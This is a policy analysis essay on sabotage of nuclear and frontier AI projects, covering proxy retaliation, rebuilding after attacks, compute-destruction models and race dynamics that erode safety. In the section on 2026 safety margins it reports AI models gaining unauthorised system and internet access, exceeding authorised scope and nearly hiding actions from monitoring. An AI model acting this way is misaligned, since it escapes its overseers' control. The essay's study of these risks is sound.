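Iran's armed allies did little when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Hezbollah, which Israel had badly weakened the year before, stayed out. The Houthis fired a few missiles at Israel, and the Iraqi militias mostly held back. Iran had to reply with its own missiles. A proxy may refuse to risk its own destruction even if it depends on its sponsor for money, so a state can't assume that the proxies it has supported for years will retaliate on its behalf.

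### Handala and Stryker

In 2026 Iran was openly at war and had less reason to hide its replies, but hackers using a false name still attacked an American company. On 11 March, Stryker, a Michigan medical-technology firm with more than 50,000 employees, reported a worldwide disruption to its computer network. A group called Handala claimed the attack and said it had wiped thousands of devices, according to The Record. The group presented itself as pro-Palestinian activists.

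Accounts of the attack and who was behind it differed at first. CBS News' *Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East* quotes Stryker as saying it had found no sign of malware, but the Justice Department later called it a destructive malware attack. Stryker made its statement only a day after the disruption and may not yet have known. CBS News also quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, calling the ties between Handala and Iran "blurry".

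On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains that it said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled. Investigators had linked the sites through shared pages for leaked data, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. SecurityWeek reports that security researchers already widely regarded Handala as a cover for a state-sponsored group. Handala's site was back within a day, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

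The National (2026) overstated the court filings when it reported that they confirm Handala was responsible for the attack on Stryker. A judge needs only probable cause to approve a seizure, and the Justice Department charged nobody when it announced this one. There is good evidence that the ministry runs the Handala persona, but it does not show who ordered the attack or whether Iran's leaders approved it beforehand.

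Handala called the attack retaliation for "ongoing cyber assaults" on the infrastructure of the Axis of Resistance, Iran's name for itself and its allies. This was a clearer public message than the 2012 attackers sent, but Iran was being bombed at the time and had many other reasons to retaliate.

### Whether deniability prevents another round

A state can benefit from using a proxy even if the rival government knows who was responsible. That government may still prefer to tell the public that it is investigating. Its leader would have to respond or look weak if the sponsor boasted, but a denial allows both governments to let the matter drop.

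Iran's record is consistent with this. The United States did not openly use force over the attacks on Aramco, the banks or Las Vegas Sands, and it did not charge anyone over the bank attacks until 2016. Levitt argues that deniability was essential to the bomb plots because neither Iran nor Hezbollah wanted to invite a full-scale military response. No such response followed. But states rarely answer cyberattacks with force, and most of the bomb plots failed, so deniability may be only part of the reason.

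Under the earlier inequality, D + H > q × K, a state can gain from a proxy attack even when an open strike would leave it worse off. An open strike with D = 4, H = 2, K = 10 and a 0.7 chance of counter-retaliation left the victim 1 behind. A proxy attack might gain only 2 in deterrence, because the rival is less certain who hit it, and 1 at home, because the government cannot boast about it. If the chance of counter-retaliation falls to 0.2, the expected loss is 2 and the state comes out 1 ahead.

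If there is also a 10% chance that the proxy kills far more people than the sponsor intended, and the rival then certainly retaliates, inflicting a loss of 20, the expected loss rises to 3.8 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). That leaves the state 0.8 worse off. On these numbers, a proxy is worth using only if the chance of this disaster is below about 1 in 18. A sponsor that keeps its distance from its agents will find it hard to know whether they are that reliable.

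States that use proxies still get blamed. After American agents foiled a 2011 plot to murder the Saudi ambassador in Washington, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Qassem Soleimani, the head of the Qods Force. The European Union put Hezbollah's military wing on its terrorist list a year after the Burgas bombing. Acting under a false name may delay a response without preventing one, though a rival in a hurry could blame the wrong state.

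The rival may also never realize that an attack was a reply. In May 2011 a bomb went off in Istanbul, and Turkish police first blamed Kurdish militants. Investigators concluded within weeks that Hezbollah and the Qods Force had been trying to kill the Israeli consul-general in revenge for Mohammadi's killing. Until then, the attack could not have deterred anyone from killing another Iranian scientist. Anderson and Sadjadpour warn that others can easily misinterpret Iran's signals, which risks unintended escalation.

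A sponsor could deny an attack in public but admit it to the rival government through a private channel. That government would then know what it was being punished for, but its voters would not. However, the sponsor would be relying on the rival to keep the admission secret, and the rival could leak it whenever that suited its interests.

### What proxies could do to an AI project

No proxy is known to have sabotaged a guarded frontier AI project, so this part is conjecture based on attacks on other kinds of targets. Iran's hackers rarely broke into well-defended American government networks and went after officials' personal accounts instead. Anderson and Sadjadpour found no case in which the hackers moved on to more sophisticated attacks against hardened targets. In 2012, the Qods Force likewise settled for weaker targets after finding embassies too well protected.

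A proxy would therefore probably attack the firms around an AI project, such as suppliers, contractors and commercial customers. These attacks could be expensive for the firms without delaying the model. Aramco kept pumping oil while its office computers were useless, and a developer could likewise continue a training run on an isolated cluster while its payroll system was down. The project would lose time only if a damaged firm supplied something the developer could not get elsewhere.

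Individual staff are also easier to reach than the cluster. In March 2026 Handala published the personal details of about 190 people it linked to the Israeli military or government, and threatened them. A similar campaign against AI researchers might persuade a few to leave, and some would be very hard to replace. It might also make the rest more determined and turn a technical dispute into a public one.

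China, Russia and the United States have much better hackers than Iran, and one of their own units working under a false name might get into a guarded project. But the false name would be less useful there than in an attack on a supplier's website, which thousands of people could plausibly have defaced. Very few organizations could corrupt a training run inside a well-defended laboratory, and the victim would already know which of them had a grievance.

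If a contractor who sells stolen data on the side did get in, they could also copy the model weights before damaging them, then offer the copy to a criminal or a third government. The sponsor, which meant to slow its rival by a few months, would instead have helped a new competitor, and it could hardly ask anyone to help recover the weights.

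## Rebuilding faster and in hiding

Even if it retaliates, a state that has lost a reactor or a training run must still decide whether to replace it. Critics of sabotage often say that the state will, because the attack makes it want the capability more, and that the new programme will be larger and hidden from outsiders.

That claim mixes up three effects. An attack can strengthen the victim's motive, destroy some of its capacity, and persuade it to conceal whatever it rebuilds. A stronger motive speeds up the work, while lost capacity and concealment usually slow it down. If a project had T months left, the attack cost it L months of work, and it now works s times as fast as before, it will finish in

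(T + L) / s

months. The attack has backfired on timing only if s is greater than 1 + L/T.

Suppose a project was 24 months from finishing and loses 8 months of work. The government adds money and staff, and the work goes 1.5 times as fast. The project now finishes in about 21 months, earlier than if nobody had attacked it. But if moving to hidden sites reduces that speed by a quarter, to 1.125 times the original, the project takes about 28 months. Someone who saw only the bigger budget would conclude that the attack had backfired, although it had delayed the project by about four months.

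### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq is the usual example of an attack that backfired. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that after the Israeli raid of 1981, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret.

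The figures may not be reliable. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who had defected from Iraq, gave the same four numbers on American television in 2003. Reiter notes that Hamza's reliability is disputed, and that a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza decided that Hamza had started to exaggerate. The war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. The programme grew, but nobody can say how much of that growth the raid caused.

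Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources that were new at the time and found that the attack set off a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. USC Dornsife quotes her description of Iraq's effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized". Carpenter and Grufman, in a summary of her article, quote her conclusion that the most important consequence was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

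Others argue that the raid caused a decisive delay. Kenneth Pollack, a former official on the US National Security Council, held that it delayed Iraq just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him for good. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, adds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and try to enrich uranium, and that it never overcame the engineering problems.

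Reiter replies that Iraq had lost very little. The CIA thought the reactor could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had noticed anything suspicious. He adds that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a weapon by 1991, so it would probably not have had a bomb by then even with the reactor intact.

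Tamsett thinks the formula's L was large, and Reiter thinks it was close to zero. Reiter has the better evidence on the reactor, but his argument depends on inspections working for a decade in a country that briefly kept inspectors out during the war with Iran. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and a plan for 1,000, and Jafar expected enough material for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. That date, 12 or 13 years after the attack, looks like a success for Israel unless Iraq would have taken even longer if left alone. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer suspect it would have, but nobody can test this.

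Iraq's concealment is less in doubt. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor, and it built the new programme at sites they were not inspecting. According to Reiter, it also asked the KGB how to disguise and disperse its facilities.

### Other attacks on nuclear facilities

Iraq alone cannot settle the question, and the other cases do not follow its pattern very closely. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys when states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. In the earlier *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Fuhrmann compared the attacks from 1942 to 2007. They found that several had delayed the target state's nuclear program, especially when the attacker destroyed something the state needed to make bomb material, but they doubted that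 strikes on Iran would delay its program much.

During the Second World War, Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment that was making heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The Germans had the plant working again within months, and gave up on it only after American bombers attacked it later in 1943. Syria does not seem to have replaced the reactor that Israel destroyed at al-Kibar, even though Israel never raided the site again.

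Syria may have been unable to rebuild without North Korean help, or afraid to try while other states were watching. Either would mean that a strong motive is not enough to make a state rebuild. Averages are also hard to learn from, because there are so few cases and because attackers choose programmes that worry them, which may be about to grow even without an attack.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuge count

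Stuxnet is a better test of lost capacity, because IAEA inspectors were counting the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, while the malware was active. In December 2010, David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 8,700 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in May 2009 to about 3,800 in August 2010, then rose to 4,800 by November.

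Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose in the meantime. Its stock, measured as uranium hexafluoride, grew by about 80 kilograms a month in the year to November 2009 and by about 120 kilograms a month over the following year.

Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence for serious damage was weak, and that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), thought Stuxnet caused a modest delay at most, partly because the attackers had to keep the damage small to stay hidden. Albright's estimate is compatible with both the delay and the rising output. Iran was getting more out of the centrifuges that still worked, and might have produced even more without Stuxnet.

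The rise in output is poor evidence that sabotage had strengthened Iran's motive. The engineers did not know at first that they were under attack, and a government has no reason to redouble its efforts in response to what it thinks are faulty bearings. Stuxnet also did not cause Iran to start building in secret, since Iran had started its hidden enrichment plant at Fordow several years earlier, and Western governments exposed the plant in September 2009.

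By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It knew about Stuxnet by then, but it had also lost several scientists to assassins and was under severe sanctions, so it is impossible to isolate Stuxnet's effect. Iran removed about two-thirds of these centrifuges under the nuclear agreement of 2015, a much larger reduction than Stuxnet achieved.

### Natanz in 2021

The attack that best fits the claim came on 11 April 2021, when an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there. Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it began within the week. Its highest level until then had been 20 per cent, and weapons need about 90.

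Judging by the timing, the explosion almost certainly prompted the announcement. But Iran was also negotiating in Vienna that month to revive the 2015 agreement, which the United States had left in 2018, and a stock of 60 per cent uranium gave it something to bargain with. Iran had also been raising its enrichment before the attack. After assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent.

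Iran also lost capacity. Its total stock of enriched uranium grew by about 270 kilograms in the quarter that included the explosion, roughly half the previous quarter's growth. A state can make purer uranium while making less of it overall, so the attack both reduced Iran's output and brought it closer to material for a bomb. Whether the attacker gained depends on which of these effects it cared about more. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further.

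Iran also started building a centrifuge assembly site under a mountain near Natanz, to replace a building there that was destroyed in a July 2020 fire Iran blamed on sabotage. Better-hidden sites help protect against a second attack, but they take years to excavate.

### Iran since June 2025

After the much heavier attacks of June 2025, many people expected Iran to rebuild quickly. That month, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges producing enriched uranium again "in a matter of months", according to Iran Front Page's *IAEA Chief Says Iran Could Rebuild Nuclear Program Within Months*. He added that bombing could not remove what Iran knew.

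Sixteen months later there was no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had identified no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). American intelligence had reached a similar view earlier that year. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) quotes written testimony by Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium.

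This seriously weakens the claim that sabotage leads the victim to rebuild a stronger programme. Iran had the engineers, the experience and, after two wars and the killing of its supreme leader, presumably a stronger motive than ever. If outrage and fear were enough to speed up a programme, we would expect Iran's to have sped up.

But Grossi's evidence covers the damaged sites, and a government that wanted to rebuild in hiding would do so elsewhere. Just before the strikes of June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began and have never seen it. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Since June 2025, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian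 fuel.

Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency cannot verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment, and that Grossi said the lack of visible repairs was no substitute for access. Satellites can pick up new roofs, roads and excavation. In October 2025 they showed renewed movement at Iran's nuclear sites but no sign that Iran was enriching more uranium, according to PBS News' *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025). Satellites cannot show what is happening inside a mountain, and a few groups of centrifuges would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

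A lack of visible activity at the damaged sites is much stronger evidence against rebuilding there than against a small hidden plant elsewhere. As a rough illustration, suppose an analyst thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Iran was rebuilding at the damaged sites, and that satellite images would show this nine times out of ten. If the images showed no activity, the analyst should lower the chance to about 6 per cent. If the analyst instead thought there was a 40 per cent chance of a small hidden plant elsewhere, which activity at the damaged sites would reveal only one time in ten, the same evidence would lower that chance to only 37.5 per cent.

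Gabbard's testimony goes further, because American intelligence can draw on informants and intercepted messages as well as pictures. But it dates from early in the year, and in November the United States was still offering up to $20 million for information on the programme, which suggests there were still important things it did not know.

Iran may also want to rebuild but be waiting until it is safer. In October President Trump was still considering new strikes, and a crew repairing a known site would have given him a target. Israel did not attack Iraq again in the ten years after 1981, whereas Iran's enemies attacked again within nine months. A state that expects another attack has good reason not to repair a damaged site, even if it badly wants the capability.

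### How long destroyed compute would set a state back

Chips are easier to replace than a reactor, but nobody has had to replace a frontier AI project's whole supply of them. A quantitative model published in July 2026 estimates how long the United States or China would take to recover from physical attacks on its compute. It measures the delay to advanced milestones, such as superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. The calculation has four steps:

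1. Set a target for effective compute, which is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Twice as much efficiency is worth as much as twice as many chips.
2. Project each country's compute. Global growth comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the share and size of each country's clusters come largely from data collected by the research institute Epoch AI.
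3. Project the algorithms, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute allows more experiments and so faster progress.
4. Remove the destroyed compute, run the projection again, and see how much later the country reaches its target.

The attacks come in three sizes, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker also stops new chips from arriving:

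| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Small: the largest data centres only | Very little delay, even when 90% of the country's compute is gone |
| Small: the chip supply chain only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium: both at once | A similar peak, which holds up better for late attacks |
| Large: both, then 90% of all new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

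The modeled delay is very roughly one to five years overall. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, it is at most three years in every scenario.

Destroying data centres achieves little because countries add more compute each year than they did the year before. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90 of them. If the country still adds the 100 units it had planned for the next year and the 200 for the year after, it will have 110 units instead of 200 after one year and 310 instead of 400 after two. Its compute will have risen from a tenth of the planned total to more than three-quarters.

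The victim's government can also take over the country's surviving chips. In the model, it can give 90% of the remaining compute, and of any built later, to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack, and after some of the small attacks it leaves the leading developer better off than if nobody had attacked.

Suppose, for example, that the leading developer has 25 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses 15 for research and 10 to serve customers. An attack destroys 80 units, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the remaining 20 to use for research. The developer now has 18 units for research, 3 more than before. If the attack had destroyed 90 units, it would have only 9. On these figures, an attacker would have to destroy more than about 83 per cent of the country's compute to reduce the developer's research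 compute, at least at first.

### Software progress and chip supply

The three-year limit depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A state that has lost 90 per cent of its chips needs algorithms ten times as efficient to get the same result from the remaining chips. That takes about 3.3 years if efficiency doubles every year, or about 13 months if it doubles every four months. New chips would shorten either wait.

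In the model, AI systems do more and more of the research themselves, so algorithms improve very quickly near the end. But progress may depend mainly on large experiments. A country that has lost its large clusters would then also lose its source of better algorithms, and three years may be too short. The model also assumes that an improvement works equally well at every scale, but researchers limited to small experiments might find methods that stop helping once they have enough chips for a large run.

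For chip supply, the results assume that the victim keeps building as planned. Private investors would probably hesitate to pay for a data centre that looked likely to be bombed. If the country in the earlier example added only half of what it had planned, it would have 60 units after a year instead of 110. Its government could pay for the rest, as the model assumes, but money would not help much if the attacker had also destroyed the factories. The only real example so far is Amazon's slow recovery in the Gulf, though Amazon had less reason to hurry than a government in a race would.

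China's share of the world's compute is also uncertain. The model starts it at about 14 per cent and reduces it to 9 by the time of the attack, on the assumption that tighter export controls will cut China's access to American chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper on export controls from the American think tank CSIS, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, which would give China about 24 per cent of the two countries' total. Chinese chips are weaker on average, which explains part of the gap between the two estimates, but if China had more chips in reserve than the model assumes, it would recover more easily than the model predicts.

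The assumption about handing chips over is probably the most favorable to the victim. An attacker would aim at the largest clusters, so many of the surviving chips would be older, weaker, and scattered across hundreds of sites owned by companies with customers to serve. A government could seize them within weeks and still need a year to make them work together on one training run. They would be useful sooner for smaller experiments, which don't require chips to share data as quickly.

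Even with these doubts, the main result is plausible. A single strike gives the victim time to recover, so an attacker that wants a lasting delay has to keep striking. American bombers had to do so in Norway, and renewed attacks and the threat of more may be why the ruins in Iran remain untouched. Against a nuclear-armed superpower, a lasting delay would require months or years of open attacks on its territory, each of which could start a war.

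### Nationalising and hiding an AI project

China already has the beginnings of a system for concentrating its compute. Its National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, is meant to pool computing from across the country, much as an electricity grid does with power. CSIS argues that China only needs to gather enough chips for one developer to keep up, not to match America's total. It also expects China to conceal large clusters, perhaps at industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity, and thinks the United States may not learn of major advances until one or two years after they happen.

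CSIS was writing about export controls, which give China reasons to centralise and hide its compute even if nobody attacks it. A rival that found a hidden cluster therefore could not conclude that an earlier attack had led China to hide it. American companies have less reason to hide their compute, since they need customers and investors. But if the government took over their chips after an attack, it could move the most sensitive work to military sites. It might also cut back on safety testing to make up for lost time.

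Nationalising compute is different from dispersing it, and the two can conflict. A project is easier to find if all its chips are in one building, but not if they merely have one owner. Splitting a training run between distant sites makes each site a less valuable target but slows communication between the chips. China is reportedly training some models this way already, though CSIS thinks the method would need technical breakthroughs to replace single large clusters.

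A frontier AI project is in some ways harder to hide than a uranium plant. It can use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, far more than a centrifuge hall, and it depends on chips that few companies make, so its suppliers know roughly how many it has bought. But research on training methods needs hardly any space. A small team that finds a way to train the same model with half the chips helps the rebuild as much as a new data centre would, and its work can't be detected by satellite.

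## What a hurried rebuild costs in AI safety

A government that takes over its developers' surviving chips also decides how carefully those developers use them. Every developer keeps some safety margin by taking time to test its systems and holding back from what it could do but hasn't yet shown to be safe. Most of these precautions take time, so a state that has just lost four months will look for ways to cut them.

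### Safety margins in 2026

The leading American developers voluntarily accepted some delays in 2026, after their models misbehaved. After OpenAI's models broke into another company in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems, expand its monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It held back some larger runs until 28 August. OpenAI said the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

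In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

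Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, where a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Even a developer that isn't in a hurry may have a smaller safety margin than it thinks.

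A government under attack would probably keep the isolation and monitoring, because they also make a second sabotage harder. It could easily keep withholding the model from the public too, since a state project can still use an unreleased model for research or hacking. But withholding it would do little good if the danger came from internal use.

Training pauses would be the hardest safety measure to defend in a cabinet meeting. They delay the work by weeks, and a risky training environment may be the one that teaches the skills a government wants for its retaliation. The government would probably also exclude outside reviewers to preserve secrecy. In the pilot review that The Straits Times describes, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

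Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company rolled back this promise in February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a state project followed the same rule, it would not pause after an attack that erased its lead.

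### How a smaller lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team's caution depends on its lead. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

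A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The paper gives the result with hardly any algebra, but it follows in three steps:

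1. To win, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s.
3. It therefore gains nothing by cutting corners as long as s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader would suffer from a disaster too, so it wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

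With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.15. Winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. If sabotage cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader has to lower s to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

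| Attack (two teams, e = 0.8) | Lead afterwards | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| The leader loses 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The leader loses 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The leader loses 1.2 | 0.6, for the other team | 0.75 | 25% |
| The laggard loses 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| The laggard loses 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, sabotage raises the risk if it hits the leader and lowers it if it hits the laggard. This is a problem for MAIM, because a state that fears a rival's dominance will usually attack a rival that is ahead. Sabotaging the leader doesn't raise the risk if it sets the leader back so far that the attacker gains as large a lead as the leader had, and can then be just as careful.

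The case for sabotaging the laggard is weaker than the table suggests. If a third team is close behind the second, setting the second back hardly widens the lead. The table also holds enmity fixed, but sabotage is likely to increase it. If an attack on the laggard widens the lead from 0.6 to 0.7 but raises enmity (e) from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.75 to 0.7, and a disaster becomes more likely than if nobody had attacked.

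### Where later models disagree

These results assume that both sides know each other's capabilities, but a victim that rebuilds in secret hides its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams with e = 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of about 59 per cent when capabilities are public and 63 per cent when they are private, so hiding makes little difference. The chance is lowest, at 37.5 per cent, when the teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a government that has just taken over its country's chips will know how many it has.

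Later work mostly finds that openness reduces risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises a result by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revealing capabilities makes a race safer, except in a highly rivalrous one where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A race between two states that have just sabotaged each other might well be that exception.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can keep changing their speed while safety advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what current safety work can handle. If the danger beyond that point is high enough, two equally capable firms can both hold back because each knows that the other would race if it didn't hold back itself. A tie can therefore be the safest position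 in this model, although it makes disaster certain in the older one.

In the restrained outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, but it adds no danger until it draws level with the leader. This seems too optimistic for a state under attack that is rebuilding in a hurry, because the model assumes that a rushed project is no more dangerous than a careful one of the same capability. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, unless the danger is very high. They wrote about companies, but they think the results might apply to the United States and China.

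In other recent models, a lead matters less or not at all. The players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) ignore the risk when they race, however large the catastrophe, so sabotage could not make them less careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each country only two options, to pause completely or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. An attack would then change the risk only if it made a country race when it would otherwise have paused. A two-week pause suggests that developers have options between these two, at least while nobody is attacking them.

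There is a little experimental evidence in addition to the mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player took either a safe step or an unsafe one that was 50% longer but added to the risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe step more often. But the researchers found this only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of their analysis and not in another. Players responded more reliably to an opponent who had just taken an unsafe step than to being behind. The setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect both sides.

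### Whether a forced delay buys useful time

The argument for sabotage as a safety measure is that an attack gives safety research the time it needs. Barnett and Scher's ratings partly support this. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as moderate in a world of mutual sabotage, and high if the American government races to build advanced AI itself.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much an extra month of development time would change the risk of catastrophe. The model follows three competing labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan presents all the figures as illustrative. One extra month would lower the chance to about 73 per cent, and four months to about 65 per cent at best. Extra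 time can also raise the risk if most of the danger comes from having powerful models in use at all, because going slower prolongs exposure to them.

But the attacker can't make the victim spend the time on safety. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, so safety research would go half as fast if the victim gave every surviving chip to the rebuild. An attack that delayed the project by four months would at first leave it with more safety knowledge at each stage than it would have had without the attack. After eight months at half speed that gain would be gone, and from then on the project would have less at each stage than if it had not been attacked. This would happen sooner if the rebuild also made up some of the four months.

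Safety researchers may also lose the system they were studying. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing, but it describes the contrary view that alignment researchers need frontier models to study and to use as assistants. A developer that pauses voluntarily can keep its best model running for its safety team. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A victim whose model is corrupted or whose cluster is destroyed has far less choice about what to keep running.

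The delay also gives the attacker time, and the attacker may be more likely than the rebuilding state to use it for safety. If the attacker is now ahead, it could use its lead for testing. But under MAIM it probably attacked because it was behind, and it will expect retaliation, so it also has reasons to hurry.

If an attack delays a state's AI project, that state is also likely to spend the delay rebuilding in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder to debate the risks in public. An attack would give the victim a better excuse to keep its work secret and limit that debate. Fewer outsiders would check the rebuilt project, and the victim's government would find it hard to trust any agreement with the attacker.

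The harm from that lost trust could outweigh the benefit of the delay. In Gan's model, a common limit on how much compute each lab puts into research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4. If two states had an even chance of agreeing on something equally effective, their average risk would be about 39.6 per cent. If sabotage gave everyone four more months but reduced the chance of agreement to 40 per cent, the average risk would rise to about 40.7 per cent. Gan was modelling labs, not hostile governments, and sabotage would not do this harm between states that had no prospect of an agreement anyway.

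### Mayak

A state that fears a rival's lead may give up a great deal of safety, as the Soviet Union did at the plutonium plant now called Mayak. Stalin's government hurried to build the plant in the Urals after the United States used atomic bombs on Japan. The first reactor started in June 1948, and within months the tubes that held its uranium fuel were corroding. Discarding the fuel would have wasted scarce uranium and delayed the bomb, so managers had workers lift it out and reuse what they could. Many of the workers received large doses of radiation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using plutonium from the plant.

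Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from. Most of the radioactivity went into the river in 1950 and 1951, after the test succeeded, so the dangerous practices continued after the rush to the first bomb was over. In 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded, contaminating a large area. The Soviet government did not admit this until 1989.

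Nobody had attacked the Soviet programme, so Mayak is evidence about haste and secrecy but not about sabotage. Its managers also knew a fair amount about the danger and let workers exceed radiation dose limits, whereas an AI developer may not know what the safe limits are. The harm at Mayak fell mainly on workers and villagers, while the leaders who set the deadline got their bomb. An AI disaster could also harm a state's leaders, which gives them more reason to be careful if they believe the warnings. They also can't count on a careless project succeeding as Stalin's did, because a badly trained model may not do what the state built it for, whereas a badly run reactor still makes plutonium.

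## Shutting out inspectors

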